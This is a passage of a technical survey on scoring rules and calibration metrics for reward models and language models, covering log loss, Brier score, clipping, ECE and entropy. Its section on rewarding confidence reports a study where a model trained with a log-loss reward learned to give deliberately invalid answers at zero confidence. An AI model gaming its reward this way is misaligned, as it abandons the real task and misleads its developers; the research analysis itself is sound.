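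Language models sometimes give the correct answer a probability near zero. *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), a paper by the company FLock.io on its own decision model, also reports results for other companies' models on 68 simple geometry questions. Two of these models, qwen3.8-max and glm-5.3, had similar accuracy (73.5% and 72.1%). Qwen's Brier score was 29% higher (0.263 against 0.204), but its log loss was 4.5 times as high (2.681 against 0.601). Qwen got 18 questions wrong. If nearly all of its log loss came from those, it typically gave their correct answers a probability of about 1 in 25,000.

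The Brier score barely reflects how extreme such errors are. If Model D gave the favourite a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.000001 on its bad pairs, its Brier score would fall only from 0.1812 to 0.1808, while its log loss would fall from 0.741 to 0.575. On a badly misjudged pair, log loss nearly equals the gap between the two rewards, so it keeps rising as the gap widens.

Log loss does not show how common the errors are. Models C and D have similar log losses, 0.727 and 0.741, although Model C is overconfident on every pair and Model D is exactly right on 98% of them. An evaluator can tell them apart by also reporting the share of total loss from the worst 2% of pairs, which is 13% for Model C and 34% for Model D.

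### The case for log loss

*Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of a 1951 lecture, suggested the logarithmic score as a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately, and connected it with information theory. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains the connection using the example of a weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/4. If it rains, that probability has to quadruple to reach 1, which corresponds to two bits of information. Log loss therefore measures how much the forecaster still had to learn from the outcome. One bit is 0.693 nats, so Model D's log loss on each failure is about 20 bits.

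Log loss also has a betting interpretation. Suppose a bettor stakes a whole bankroll on every pair, splitting it between the two responses in proportion to a model's probabilities, and a bookmaker doubles the amount staked on the winner. If the model gave the winner probability p, the bankroll is multiplied by 2p. Over many pairs, the typical growth factor per pair is e^(0.693 − log loss). The bankroll grows by 21% per pair with Model A and 14% with Model B, and shrinks by 3% with Model C and 5% with Model D. Model D's good predictions on 98% of pairs can't make up for the failures on the rest, which each lose nearly the whole bankroll. Log loss therefore ranks models correctly when errors compound in this way, but the case for it is weaker when each error does limited damage.

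A third argument is that log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose four responses compete, and one model gives the winner 0.5 and a single rival 0.5. Another gives the winner 0.45 and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The first model has the better log loss (0.693 against 0.799) because it gave the winner more probability, but the second has the better many-outcome Brier score (0.403 against 0.5). McCutcheon objects that the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. In his example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the die isn't rolled, but two forecasters who gave heads the same probability can still get different Brier scores because they disagreed about the die.

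Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, provided that the score is a differentiable function of that probability. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without assuming differentiability. Both results need at least three outcomes. With two, the probability of one outcome fixes the other, so the Brier score also has this property. The property is therefore not a reason to prefer log loss for preference probabilities. For ordered ratings it can even count against log loss, which gives no credit for probability placed on ratings close to the correct one.

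Log loss also gives the same total whether an evaluator scores a prediction as a whole or adds up the scores of its parts. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses by choosing the best and then the better of the other two. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of the two choices, so its log loss is the sum of their log losses.

The Brier score lacks this property, so scoring events separately or jointly can change which forecaster ranks higher. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, while another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. Adding the Brier scores for the two cities gives 0.500 and 0.484, so the second forecaster does better. Scoring the four possible combinations of weather gives 0.750 and 0.844, so the first does better.

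### The case for the Brier score

The Brier score's main practical advantage is that no single item can dominate the average. In a test set of 100 pairs, each of Model D's failures adds 0.138 to its mean log loss but only 0.01 to its mean Brier score. Model D's standard error is about 25% of its log loss and 12% of its Brier score. About one test set in six would contain no failures, and Model D would then usually have a better log loss than Model B, reversing their true order. For Model A, which makes no extreme predictions, log loss is the more stable measure, with a standard error of about 10% of its value, compared with 12% for the Brier score.

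The Brier score is also less affected by wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong on a benchmark with objectively correct answers. A model that always assigns the correct response a probability of 0.9999 then has a log loss of 0.092, while one that always assigns it 0.97 has a log loss of 0.065, so the more accurate model looks worse. Their Brier scores are 0.0100 and 0.0103, so the more accurate model still scores slightly better. Evaluators should therefore check the items with the highest log loss before attributing the loss to the model, since some may be labelling errors.

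The economist Reinhard Selten made the classical case for the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, in 1998. He objected that the logarithmic rule gives an infinite score when an event assigned zero probability happens, which makes assigning it zero "an unforgivable sin". He also argued that the rule is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, since one can rarely tell from theory whether an unlikely event has a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰.

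McCutcheon replies that such mistakes add little to the log loss on average, because the event almost never happens. If its true probability is 10⁻⁵, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ raises the expected log loss by about 0.0001 nats. This reply works well for expected scores but less well for a finite test set. If the event occurs once among 1,000 items, the forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 0.023 nats to the mean log loss, and a forecast of 10⁻⁵ adds half as much. Neither argument justifies the forecasts of Model D, which gives a probability of one in a million to events that happen 90% of the time.

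Selten's other main argument was that a fair score should be symmetric. If one forecaster says 0.5 when the true probability is 0.25, and another says 0.25 when it is 0.5, the score should penalize their errors equally. The Brier score does, adding 0.0625 to each forecaster's expected loss, while log loss adds 0.131 for the first and 0.144 for the second. Selten proved that the quadratic rule is the only one that satisfies this requirement together with three other axioms.

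McCutcheon replies that the symmetry disappears when the predictions are part of a larger prediction. Suppose the two forecasters are predicting independent events, and each also gives the correct probability for the other's event. Neither has made a new mistake, yet their expected Brier scores over the four combinations of events are now 0.750 and 0.766. Under log loss, the added losses remain 0.131 and 0.144.

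Symmetry also may not be desirable for reward models. Assigning a probability of one in a million to an event whose true probability is 90% adds 12.1 nats to the expected log loss, while the reverse error adds 2.3. The Brier score adds 0.81 in both cases. A developer who is especially worried about false claims of near-impossibility has a reason to prefer log loss.

### Clipping

Evaluators often reduce the effect of extreme predictions by clipping, which replaces every probability below a lower limit with that limit and every probability above an upper limit with that limit. Some limit is necessary if a model can output exactly zero, since one wrong zero makes the average log loss infinite. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, each of Model D's failures has a log loss of 4.6 instead of 13.8, so the choice of limits determines the model's place in the ranking.

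| Limits | A | B | C | D | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.727 | 0.741 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.727 | 0.617 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.727 | 0.575 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.665 | 0.547 | A, D, B, C |

With the widest clipping in the table, log loss ranks the models in the same order as the Brier score. Even a clipping limit of one in 100,000 would move Model D ahead of Model C. Two papers that report log loss on the same data can therefore rank the same models differently if they use different limits, and readers can't detect this unless both papers state their limits.

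Clipped log loss is still proper but no longer strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.003 and the lower limit is 0.01, every report from 0 to 0.01 gets the same score. Clipping therefore removes any incentive to report 0.003 rather than 0.000001, even though log loss is supposed to expose that kind of error.

Shrinking every probability towards the middle before calculating the log loss makes the rule improper. For example, an evaluator could replace p with 0.01 + 0.98p. If the true probability is 0.9, the best report is then about 0.908, because that shrinks to 0.9. A model trained on this score would learn to report probabilities that are slightly too extreme.

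### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

Boundedness matters differently when a model chooses the answer on which its confidence will be scored. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer a question and state the probability that their answer was correct. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no incentive to report low confidence when it is guessing. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence from this reward.

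Suppose the chosen answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p honestly. Its expected reward is then

with the Brier score: p − p(1 − p) = p²

with log loss: p − entropy of p = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first expression always rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The second falls from 0 at p = 0 before rising to 1 at p = 1. It is −0.193 at p = 0.5 and stays negative until p reaches about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct can therefore get a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

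Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. If a correct answer earns λ and the penalty is a proper loss S, then the expected reward never falls as p rises if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

where S(p, 1) is the loss for stating p when the answer is correct, and S(p, 0) is the loss when it is wrong. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

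But a larger λ makes the problem much rarer. With λ = 10, a deliberately wrong answer is advantageous only if the best available answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. Clipping removes the problem if λ is large enough. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, the difference can't exceed 6.9, so any λ of at least 6.9 satisfies the condition.

To test the prediction, Damani and colleagues designed a task with high unavoidable uncertainty. The model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 10,000 examples with each reward. The model trained with the Brier reward predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. The model trained with the log reward gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero. Its Brier score and calibration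 error were also zero, because it gave its wrong answers a confidence of 0.

The same failure didn't occur on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The log version had an accuracy of 59.5% and an expected calibration error of 0.07 there, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Both were far better calibrated than a model trained only for correctness, which had an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. Damani and colleagues think that the failure depends on the data and the model's size.

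A bounded penalty alone doesn't preserve accuracy. Further training of the correctness-trained model with the Brier score as its only reward also reduced its accuracy to zero. A model that writes its own solution and then rates it can improve its score by writing a wrong solution and giving it a low rating, but a reward model that scores pairs chosen by someone else can't.

### Five scoring rules as training rewards

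If a model can't choose what it predicts, every strictly proper rule gives it the same incentive to report the true probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, to predict yes-or-no news events from articles published before a cutoff date. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and the event happened in 28.5% of the test cases. Every version trained for 200 steps, with eight sampled forecasts per question, and differed only in the reward.

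Turtel and colleagues used the spherical rule and two rules from the beta family, in addition to log loss and the Brier score. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). A beta rule sets how much weight each decision threshold receives. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 0.5, and Beta(1,1) corresponds to the Brier score. They clipped probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped log loss at about 6.9, so their experiment did not test an unbounded reward.

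In the table, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
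| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with any of the five rules improved the Brier score, and four of them improved it by more than they differed from one another. Beta(8,8) did worst on every measure except AUC, possibly because it gives little weight to the difference between a 5% and a 15% chance. That difference matters when most events don't happen.

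With one training run per rule, the model trained with log loss had the best log loss and the model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score, but their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005. Turtel and colleagues then trained three models with each of these two rewards. The log-trained models had the better average on both log loss (0.5126 against 0.5242) and the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUC was the same. The Brier scores of individual runs with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so one run per reward isn't enough to tell which reward is better.

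Li and colleagues found that their automated raters did clearly better with the Brier reward than with a log reward clipped at the same limits. Turtel and colleagues found no such disadvantage for the log reward, so the earlier result may not apply to other models and tasks.

The two rewards differed most clearly in the kind of error their models made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise, where noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. Across the three runs, the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Taking the mean or median of several forecasts reduces noise but can't add information. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts for each question in the original comparison, the Brier-trained model had a lower log loss (0.5029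 against 0.5050) and a lower Brier score (0.1610 against 0.1627). The better training reward may therefore depend on whether a developer will use one output from the model or combine several.

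## Calibration error: whether stated probabilities match frequencies

Calibration error measures only the reliability part of a score: how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. A model is calibrated if, for every probability α that it states,

P(the event happens | the model states α) = α

The condition applies to groups of predictions with the same value, so a calibrated model can give the wrong probability for every individual pair. Model B, for example, is calibrated even though the true probability is never the 0.75 it predicts.

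### Computing the expected calibration error

Most models rarely output exactly the same probability twice. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare two numbers in each bin: the average stated probability p̄, and the share o of cases in which the event happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions n in each bin out of N in total:

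ECE = Σ (n/N) · |p̄ − o|

The four example models output so few different values that each value can have its own bin. The event is again that the favourite wins.

| Model | Stated probability | Share of pairs | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | |
| | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.045 | |
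| | 0.9 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.195 |
| D | 0.9 | 48% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | |
| | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | |
| | 0.000001 | 2% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Model B has the same ECE as Model A because it is worse only in resolution, which ECE doesn't measure. Any model that always states the overall frequency gets a perfect ECE, however little it has learned. Park and colleagues warn that binned metrics can give good scores to models that collapse in this way. Choosing models by ECE alone could therefore select one that states the same probability for every question.

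Model B's weakness shows up if the evaluator can tell clear pairs from close ones and calculates ECE separately for each group, which gives 0.15 for both. On real data, the groups might be subjects, languages or types of prompt. This check finds only the differences that the evaluator thought to look for.

ECE also gives Model D a small penalty, less than a tenth of Model C's, although Model D has the worst log loss of the four. The average calibration error (ACE) weights every occupied bin equally, which reverses their order, with 0.195 for Model C and 0.3 for Model D. But a bin with five predictions then counts as much as one with five thousand, so a handful of cases can determine the result.

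One advantage of ECE over the Brier score is that, with enough data, a perfect model scores zero even when people disagree. This holds only if the labels match what the model is supposed to predict. When the labels are instead the winners of ten-person votes, the ECE is 0.14 for Model A and 0.05 for the overconfident Model C.

### Counting each pair in both orders

Real datasets usually store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response, without identifying a favourite. If the evaluator uses the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, that event happens every time, so the observed frequency is 1 in every bin. ECE then equals one minus the average probability given to the chosen response. This is the average absolute error, the improper score that ranks the overconfident Model C above Model A.

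Randomizing the order of the two responses solves this problem but makes the result depend partly on the random draw. *RewardUQ* instead counts every pair twice, once in each order, with the opposite label the second time. Model A then predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for a clear pair, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a close pair. The ECEs of the four models stay the same, because every gap appears again with the same size and the opposite sign. The second copy adds no information, so a thousand pairs still provide only a thousand observations.

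When a model calculates preferences from rewards, swapping the two responses changes p to 1 − p, so the only constant prediction it can make is 0.5. That prediction gives an ECE of zero but can't identify the better response. A language model that writes out a probability lacks this built-in symmetry and might give the first response 0.6 in every pair. If the evaluator runs each pair in both orders, the average prediction is 0.6 but the first response is preferred exactly half the time. The resulting ECE of 0.1 comes from the model's bias towards the first response.

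Counting both orders also makes it important to use an even number of equal-width bins. With an odd number, the middle bin is centered on 0.5 and contains both copies of every pair that falls into it. For a reward-based model, the average prediction and observed frequency in that bin are then both 0.5, whatever the annotators chose, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. *RewardUQ* found that the predictions of smaller models cluster around 0.5, so the middle bin would hide any miscalibration in many of their predictions.

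### Sampling noise and the choice of bins

With a finite test set, even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero. Suppose a bin contains 100 predictions near 0.75, and these stated probabilities are correct. The observed frequency will rarely be exactly 0.75, because it has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 0.043. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out across bins. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.035. If every bin is like this one, the model's expected ECE is 0.035, almost twice Model D's true calibration error.

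Sampling noise inflates ECE more as the number of bins grows. For N independent predictions in B bins, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of at most about 0.4 × √(B/N) from noise alone. This bound is 0.04 for 1,000 predictions in 10 bins and 0.08 for 350 predictions in 15 bins. An ECE of 0.05 could therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration in a large test set but no evidence of it in a small one.

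Evaluators can find the noise level for a particular test by simulation. They keep the model's predictions, draw artificial labels from those probabilities, and calculate the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs expected from a perfectly calibrated model, and only a value above this range indicates a real problem. Evaluators can also square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Sampling noise raises the expected squared gap in a bin by o(1 − o)/n, where o is the true frequency, and they can estimate and subtract this amount.

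Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide errors. Suppose a model states 0.72 for pairs whose true probability is 0.78, and 0.78 for equally many pairs whose true probability is 0.72. Every prediction is off by 0.06, but in a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 the average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Wide bins matter less when all the errors are in the same direction. Model C has an ECE of 0.195 whether or not its predictions of 0.9 and 0.99 share a bin, because it overestimates the favourite's probability in both groups.

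Equal-width bins are the usual choice, but they can leave some bins almost empty and put most of the data into one or two others. Bins with equal numbers of predictions make the noise more even across bins, but they cover a wide range of probabilities where predictions are sparse. Neither choice is right for every model, so a difference between two models is more convincing if it persists under several binning schemes. ECEs from different papers may not be comparable. For example, Ma and colleagues use 12 equal-width bins that extend slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, while several other papers use 10.

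Some methods avoid bins. A kernel estimate compares each prediction with a weighted average of the outcomes of similar predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight. This removes the sharp boundaries between bins, but the evaluator still has to decide how close counts as similar. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve that best maps predictions to observed frequencies, and the resulting improvement in the Brier score measures miscalibration. It doesn't require a bin width, but the curve also fits some of the noise in a small sample.

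### Intervals and full distributions

When a model gives bounds on a preference probability, *RewardUQ* checks whether the observed frequency falls outside them. It sorts the lower bounds into bins and measures how far the average lower bound exceeds the observed frequency, counting zero if it doesn't. It does the same for upper bounds that are too low:

lower error = Σ (n/N) · max(average lower bound − o, 0)

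upper error = Σ (n/N) · max(o − average upper bound, 0)

If each pair counts in both orders, the two errors are equal, because a lower bound of 0.8 for one response is an upper bound of 0.2 for the other. *RewardUQ* calls their common value the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

Suppose Model C gives the favourite a range of 0.8 to 0.95 on close pairs and 0.9 to 0.999 on clear ones. The true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.9, so the only violation is on the close pairs, where the lower bound is 0.2 too high. Close pairs are half of the total, and the violation counts in only one of the two orders, so the EBCE is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. Model C's ECE is almost four times as large, because it also includes errors inside the range and counts each error in both orders. *RewardUQ* reports ECEs below 0.1 and EBCEs below 0.01 for the two model sizes it examines in detail. A range from 0 to 1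 always has an EBCE of zero, so the lower EBCE doesn't mean that the bounds are more informative than the predictions.

Coverage is the corresponding check for intervals that should contain a directly observable value, such as a rating. It is the share of observations that fall inside their intervals, and should be close to 90% for 90% intervals. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, note that a model can reach any coverage by widening its intervals, and that coverage can be right overall but wrong for particular inputs.

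One attempt to fix the first problem is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). It is the average interval width divided by the range of the outcomes, and when coverage c is below its target λ, this is multiplied by a penalty:

CWC = width × (1 + e^(−η(c − λ)))

The constant η sets how severe the penalty is. Wibbeke and colleagues tested metrics of this kind on 26 datasets and found CWC to be one of the two most dependable. But CWC has a serious flaw because it multiplies the width by the penalty, so intervals of zero width get the best possible score of zero even if they contain none of the outcomes. The interval score avoids this by adding the penalty to the width instead.

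Their other recommendation, the expected normalized calibration error, groups predictions by their stated standard deviation. In each group, it measures the difference between the stated standard deviation and the typical size of the actual errors, as a fraction of the stated standard deviation. Many of the metrics they tested gave conflicting results about whether the same adjustment had improved a model, so researchers can make a method look successful by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

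For a full distribution, the probability integral transform (PIT) checks intervals of every size at once. It is the predicted probability of a value at or below the observed one, u = F(y). If the predictions are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many u values is flat. Distributions that are too narrow make the histogram U-shaped, because too many outcomes land in the tails. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a slope means the predictions are systematically too high or too low. If a Gaussian model has the right mean but predicts half the true standard deviation, 41% of outcomes fall outside its 90% intervals instead of 10%.

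Ratings need a small adjustment because F, the predicted cumulative distribution, rises in steps. If the ordinal model gives a response probability 0.2 of a rating of 6, 0.5 of 7 and 0.3 of 8, and the annotator rates it 7, the evaluator draws u at random between 0.2 and 0.7. When success rates are estimated from only a few attempts, sampling noise makes even a correct distribution look too narrow.

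Ma and colleagues use the same idea to decide when to stop training. At each quantile level, they calculate the share of observations at or below the predicted quantile, which should equal the level. They keep the version of the model with the smallest total discrepancy across all levels. Like ECE, this check and the PIT can't reveal that a model has learned nothing about individual cases. For example, a model that predicts the overall distribution of ratings for every response has a perfectly flat PIT histogram.

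### Rankings of several responses

A model can be calibrated on pairs of responses without being calibrated on which of several responses is best, which is what matters in best-of-N selection. Suppose that people are equally likely to rank responses X, Y and Z in any of the six possible orders. A model gives probability 1/3 to the order X, Y, Z, another 1/3 to Z, Y, X, and 1/12 to each of the other four. For every pair, it correctly gives each response a 1/2 chance of ranking higher. But it gives Y only a 1/6 chance of being best, when the true chance is 1/3.

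This example comes from *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), which shows how the different kinds of calibration are related. Calibration on full rankings guarantees calibration on every smaller question, such as which of two responses ranks higher or which responses come first. The reverse isn't true, and with three or more responses, neither calibration on pairs nor calibration on the top place guarantees the other.

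With more than two outcomes, calibration has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires every outcome's frequency to match its predicted probability across all prompts for which the model predicts the same full distribution. The weak version checks the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose a model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three responses on half of the prompts, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the other half. If the second response is best in 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, its overall frequency is 30%, so the prediction of 0.3 passes the weak test but fails the strong one. ECE normally tests only the weak version.

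ECE becomes uninformative for long rankings because each ranking has a very small probability. If an evaluator averages ECE over every possible ranking of m responses, the result can't exceed 2/m!. For five responses, this limit is 0.017, even for a model that is always certain of a wrong order. Thies and colleagues kept only the most common rankings, which together made up 95% of those observed, but ECE was still close to zero for rankings of 15 films. Nearly all of their models had high ECEs on pairs and triples despite low ECEs on longer rankings. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs and moving to longer rankings only if the model is well calibrated on pairs.

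They also tested a way of getting full rankings from pairs. The best-calibrated method for pairs trained a separate classifier for each pair of items. When they converted its probabilities into a distribution over full rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, calibration became poor. A reward model needs the same extension to predict the best of several responses:

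P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

Thies and colleagues applied Plackett-Luce to reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones. (Their appendix writes the formula without the exponentials, so "reward" there has to mean e^r.) They pooled the four predictions for each prompt and used ten equal-width bins. Models with a lower ECE tended to score higher on the benchmark. The relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small mistake can make an answer completely wrong.

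This correlation holds for the models on the leaderboard but isn't a general property of the metric. A model that gave each of the four responses a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero but could not identify the correct one.

### Overestimated success probabilities in process reward models

Process reward models offer the clearest evidence of miscalibration, because evaluators can estimate the true success probabilities by repeated sampling. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest small open models of this kind, with six language models solving problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the harder 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then recalibrated the reward model with quantile regression on solutions to 500 separate training questions and used the median prediction as its estimate.

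| Solver | MATH500 ECE, before | After | AIME ECE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Before recalibration, the error was larger on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six solvers. The MATH500 errors fit the finding that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers, but on AIME the two R1 models, which are among the stronger solvers, have the largest errors. This may be because the weakest solver makes obvious mistakes on AIME that the reward model detects, while stronger solvers write plausible steps that still lead to a wrong answer.

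Always predicting zero would roughly match the lowest ECE in the table, 0.004, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems. The choice of weights can change whether recalibration appears to help. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, recalibration reduced ECE from 0.098 to 0.086 but raised ACE from 0.098 to 0.123.

ECE doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Park and colleagues therefore also report the positive Brier score, which squares only the overestimates:

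positive Brier score = average of max(predicted − observed success rate, 0)²

Before recalibration, overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the ordinary Brier score on MATH500 and at least 97% on AIME. The positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates, is useful for measuring this share but shouldn't be a target, since a model that always predicts zero gets a perfect score. It also adds no information for preference pairs, because an overestimate for one response is an equal underestimate for the other, so counting both orders always gives half the ordinary Brier score.

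The overestimates may come from a mismatch between solvers. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error into two parts:

prediction − success probability of the current solver

= (prediction − success probability of the training solver)

+ (success probability of the training solver − success probability of the current solver)

The first part is the reward model's own error. The second part is positive when the solver that produced the training labels was stronger than the solver now in use. In an experiment on mathematics problems with images, when the training and test labels came from the same source, errors on familiar problems centred on zero. When a weaker model completed the solutions, the reward model overestimated the weaker model's chances of success, especially on unfamiliar problems. The two tests used different sets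 of problems, so the solver wasn't the only difference between them.

The paper's own method, BayesianPRM, combines 20 small output layers. For each partial solution, a separate network gives more weight to the layers it estimates to be reliable, and a second step shifts weight towards the layers with lower predictions. On four benchmarks, with 1,000 partial solutions each, its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard process reward model. The positive Brier score fell from 0.195 to 0.148. Lower predictions alone could have caused that drop, but the ordinary Brier score also fell, from 0.209 to 0.173.

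A further experiment supports the mismatch explanation. When the solver used in testing also produced the labels for the weighting network, the average ECE of BayesianPRM fell to 0.126, compared with 0.187 for quantile regression with the same labels. Three simpler corrections, including temperature scaling, had ECEs of 0.280 to 0.297, worse than the uncorrected standard model, although that model had slightly more training data. The simpler methods adjust every prediction of a given value, such as 0.8, in the same way, so they fail when that value corresponds to a different success rate on new problems. The downward shift in BayesianPRM is also a fixed assumption, and it could cause underestimates with a solver stronger than the one that produced the training labels.

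Ma and colleagues compared quantile regression with their own method, which uses optimal transport to learn the whole distribution of success probabilities. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B on MATH500, each method did better on one of the two main metrics.

| Method | Brier score | Positive Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.245 | 0.239 | 0.283 |
| Quantile regression | 0.174 | 0.122 | 0.048 |
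| Optimal transport | 0.140 | 0.121 | 0.131 |

Quantile regression has the better ECE, so its predictions are closer to the observed success rates on average within each bin. Optimal transport has the better Brier score, probably because it separates promising partial solutions from hopeless ones more effectively. If so, it is the more useful starting point for recalibration, which can't improve resolution. The metrics also disagreed in two of the other eleven combinations of solver and dataset, and in both, optimal transport had the better ECE.

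This comparison calls for caution because the MATH500 figures include questions that Ma and colleagues used for training. They also evaluated optimal transport by its mean prediction and quantile regression by its median, although both the Brier score and ECE favour predictions of the mean. On AIME, where all the questions were new, optimal transport had the better ECE for all six solvers and the better Brier score for five. Its ECE was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for every solver except the weakest.

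Results for quantile regression also vary widely between implementations. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B on AIME, Park and colleagues report an ECE of 0.087 after recalibration, while the version Ma and colleagues trained has an ECE of 0.517. The original reward model's ECE differs too, at 0.401 in the first paper and 0.684 in the second. The advantage of optimal transport therefore holds only against Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression.

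## Entropy: when a more concentrated prediction is a better one

Calibration error can't distinguish Model A from Model B, which predicts 0.75 for every pair, so evaluators often report a measure of concentration alongside it. The usual choice is entropy. For predicted probabilities pⱼ over several outcomes, it is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The lowest possible expected log loss is the entropy of the true probabilities, but evaluators report the entropy of the model's own predictions. For a predicted preference probability, this entropy is 0.693 nats at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

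Entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is, not how accurate it is, because the formula doesn't include the outcome. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same response both have an entropy of 0.325, whichever response wins. If a bug swapped Model A's outputs, so that it gave the favourite 0.1 on clear pairs and 0.4 on close ones, its mean entropy would stay at 0.499 but its log loss would rise to 1.418.

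Lower mean entropy does not always mean a better model. Among the four example models, Model C has the lowest at 0.19, followed by D at 0.49, A at 0.50 and B at 0.56, but Model C is badly overconfident. Model D, with its one-in-a-million predictions, also has lower mean entropy than the model that outputs the true probabilities.

Rescaling the rewards can also lower a model's entropy. Under Bradley-Terry, multiplying every reward by a constant greater than 1 pushes all the preference probabilities towards 0 or 1, as the table shows for Model A.

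| Rewards multiplied by | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Mean entropy | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.342 | 0.572 | 75% |
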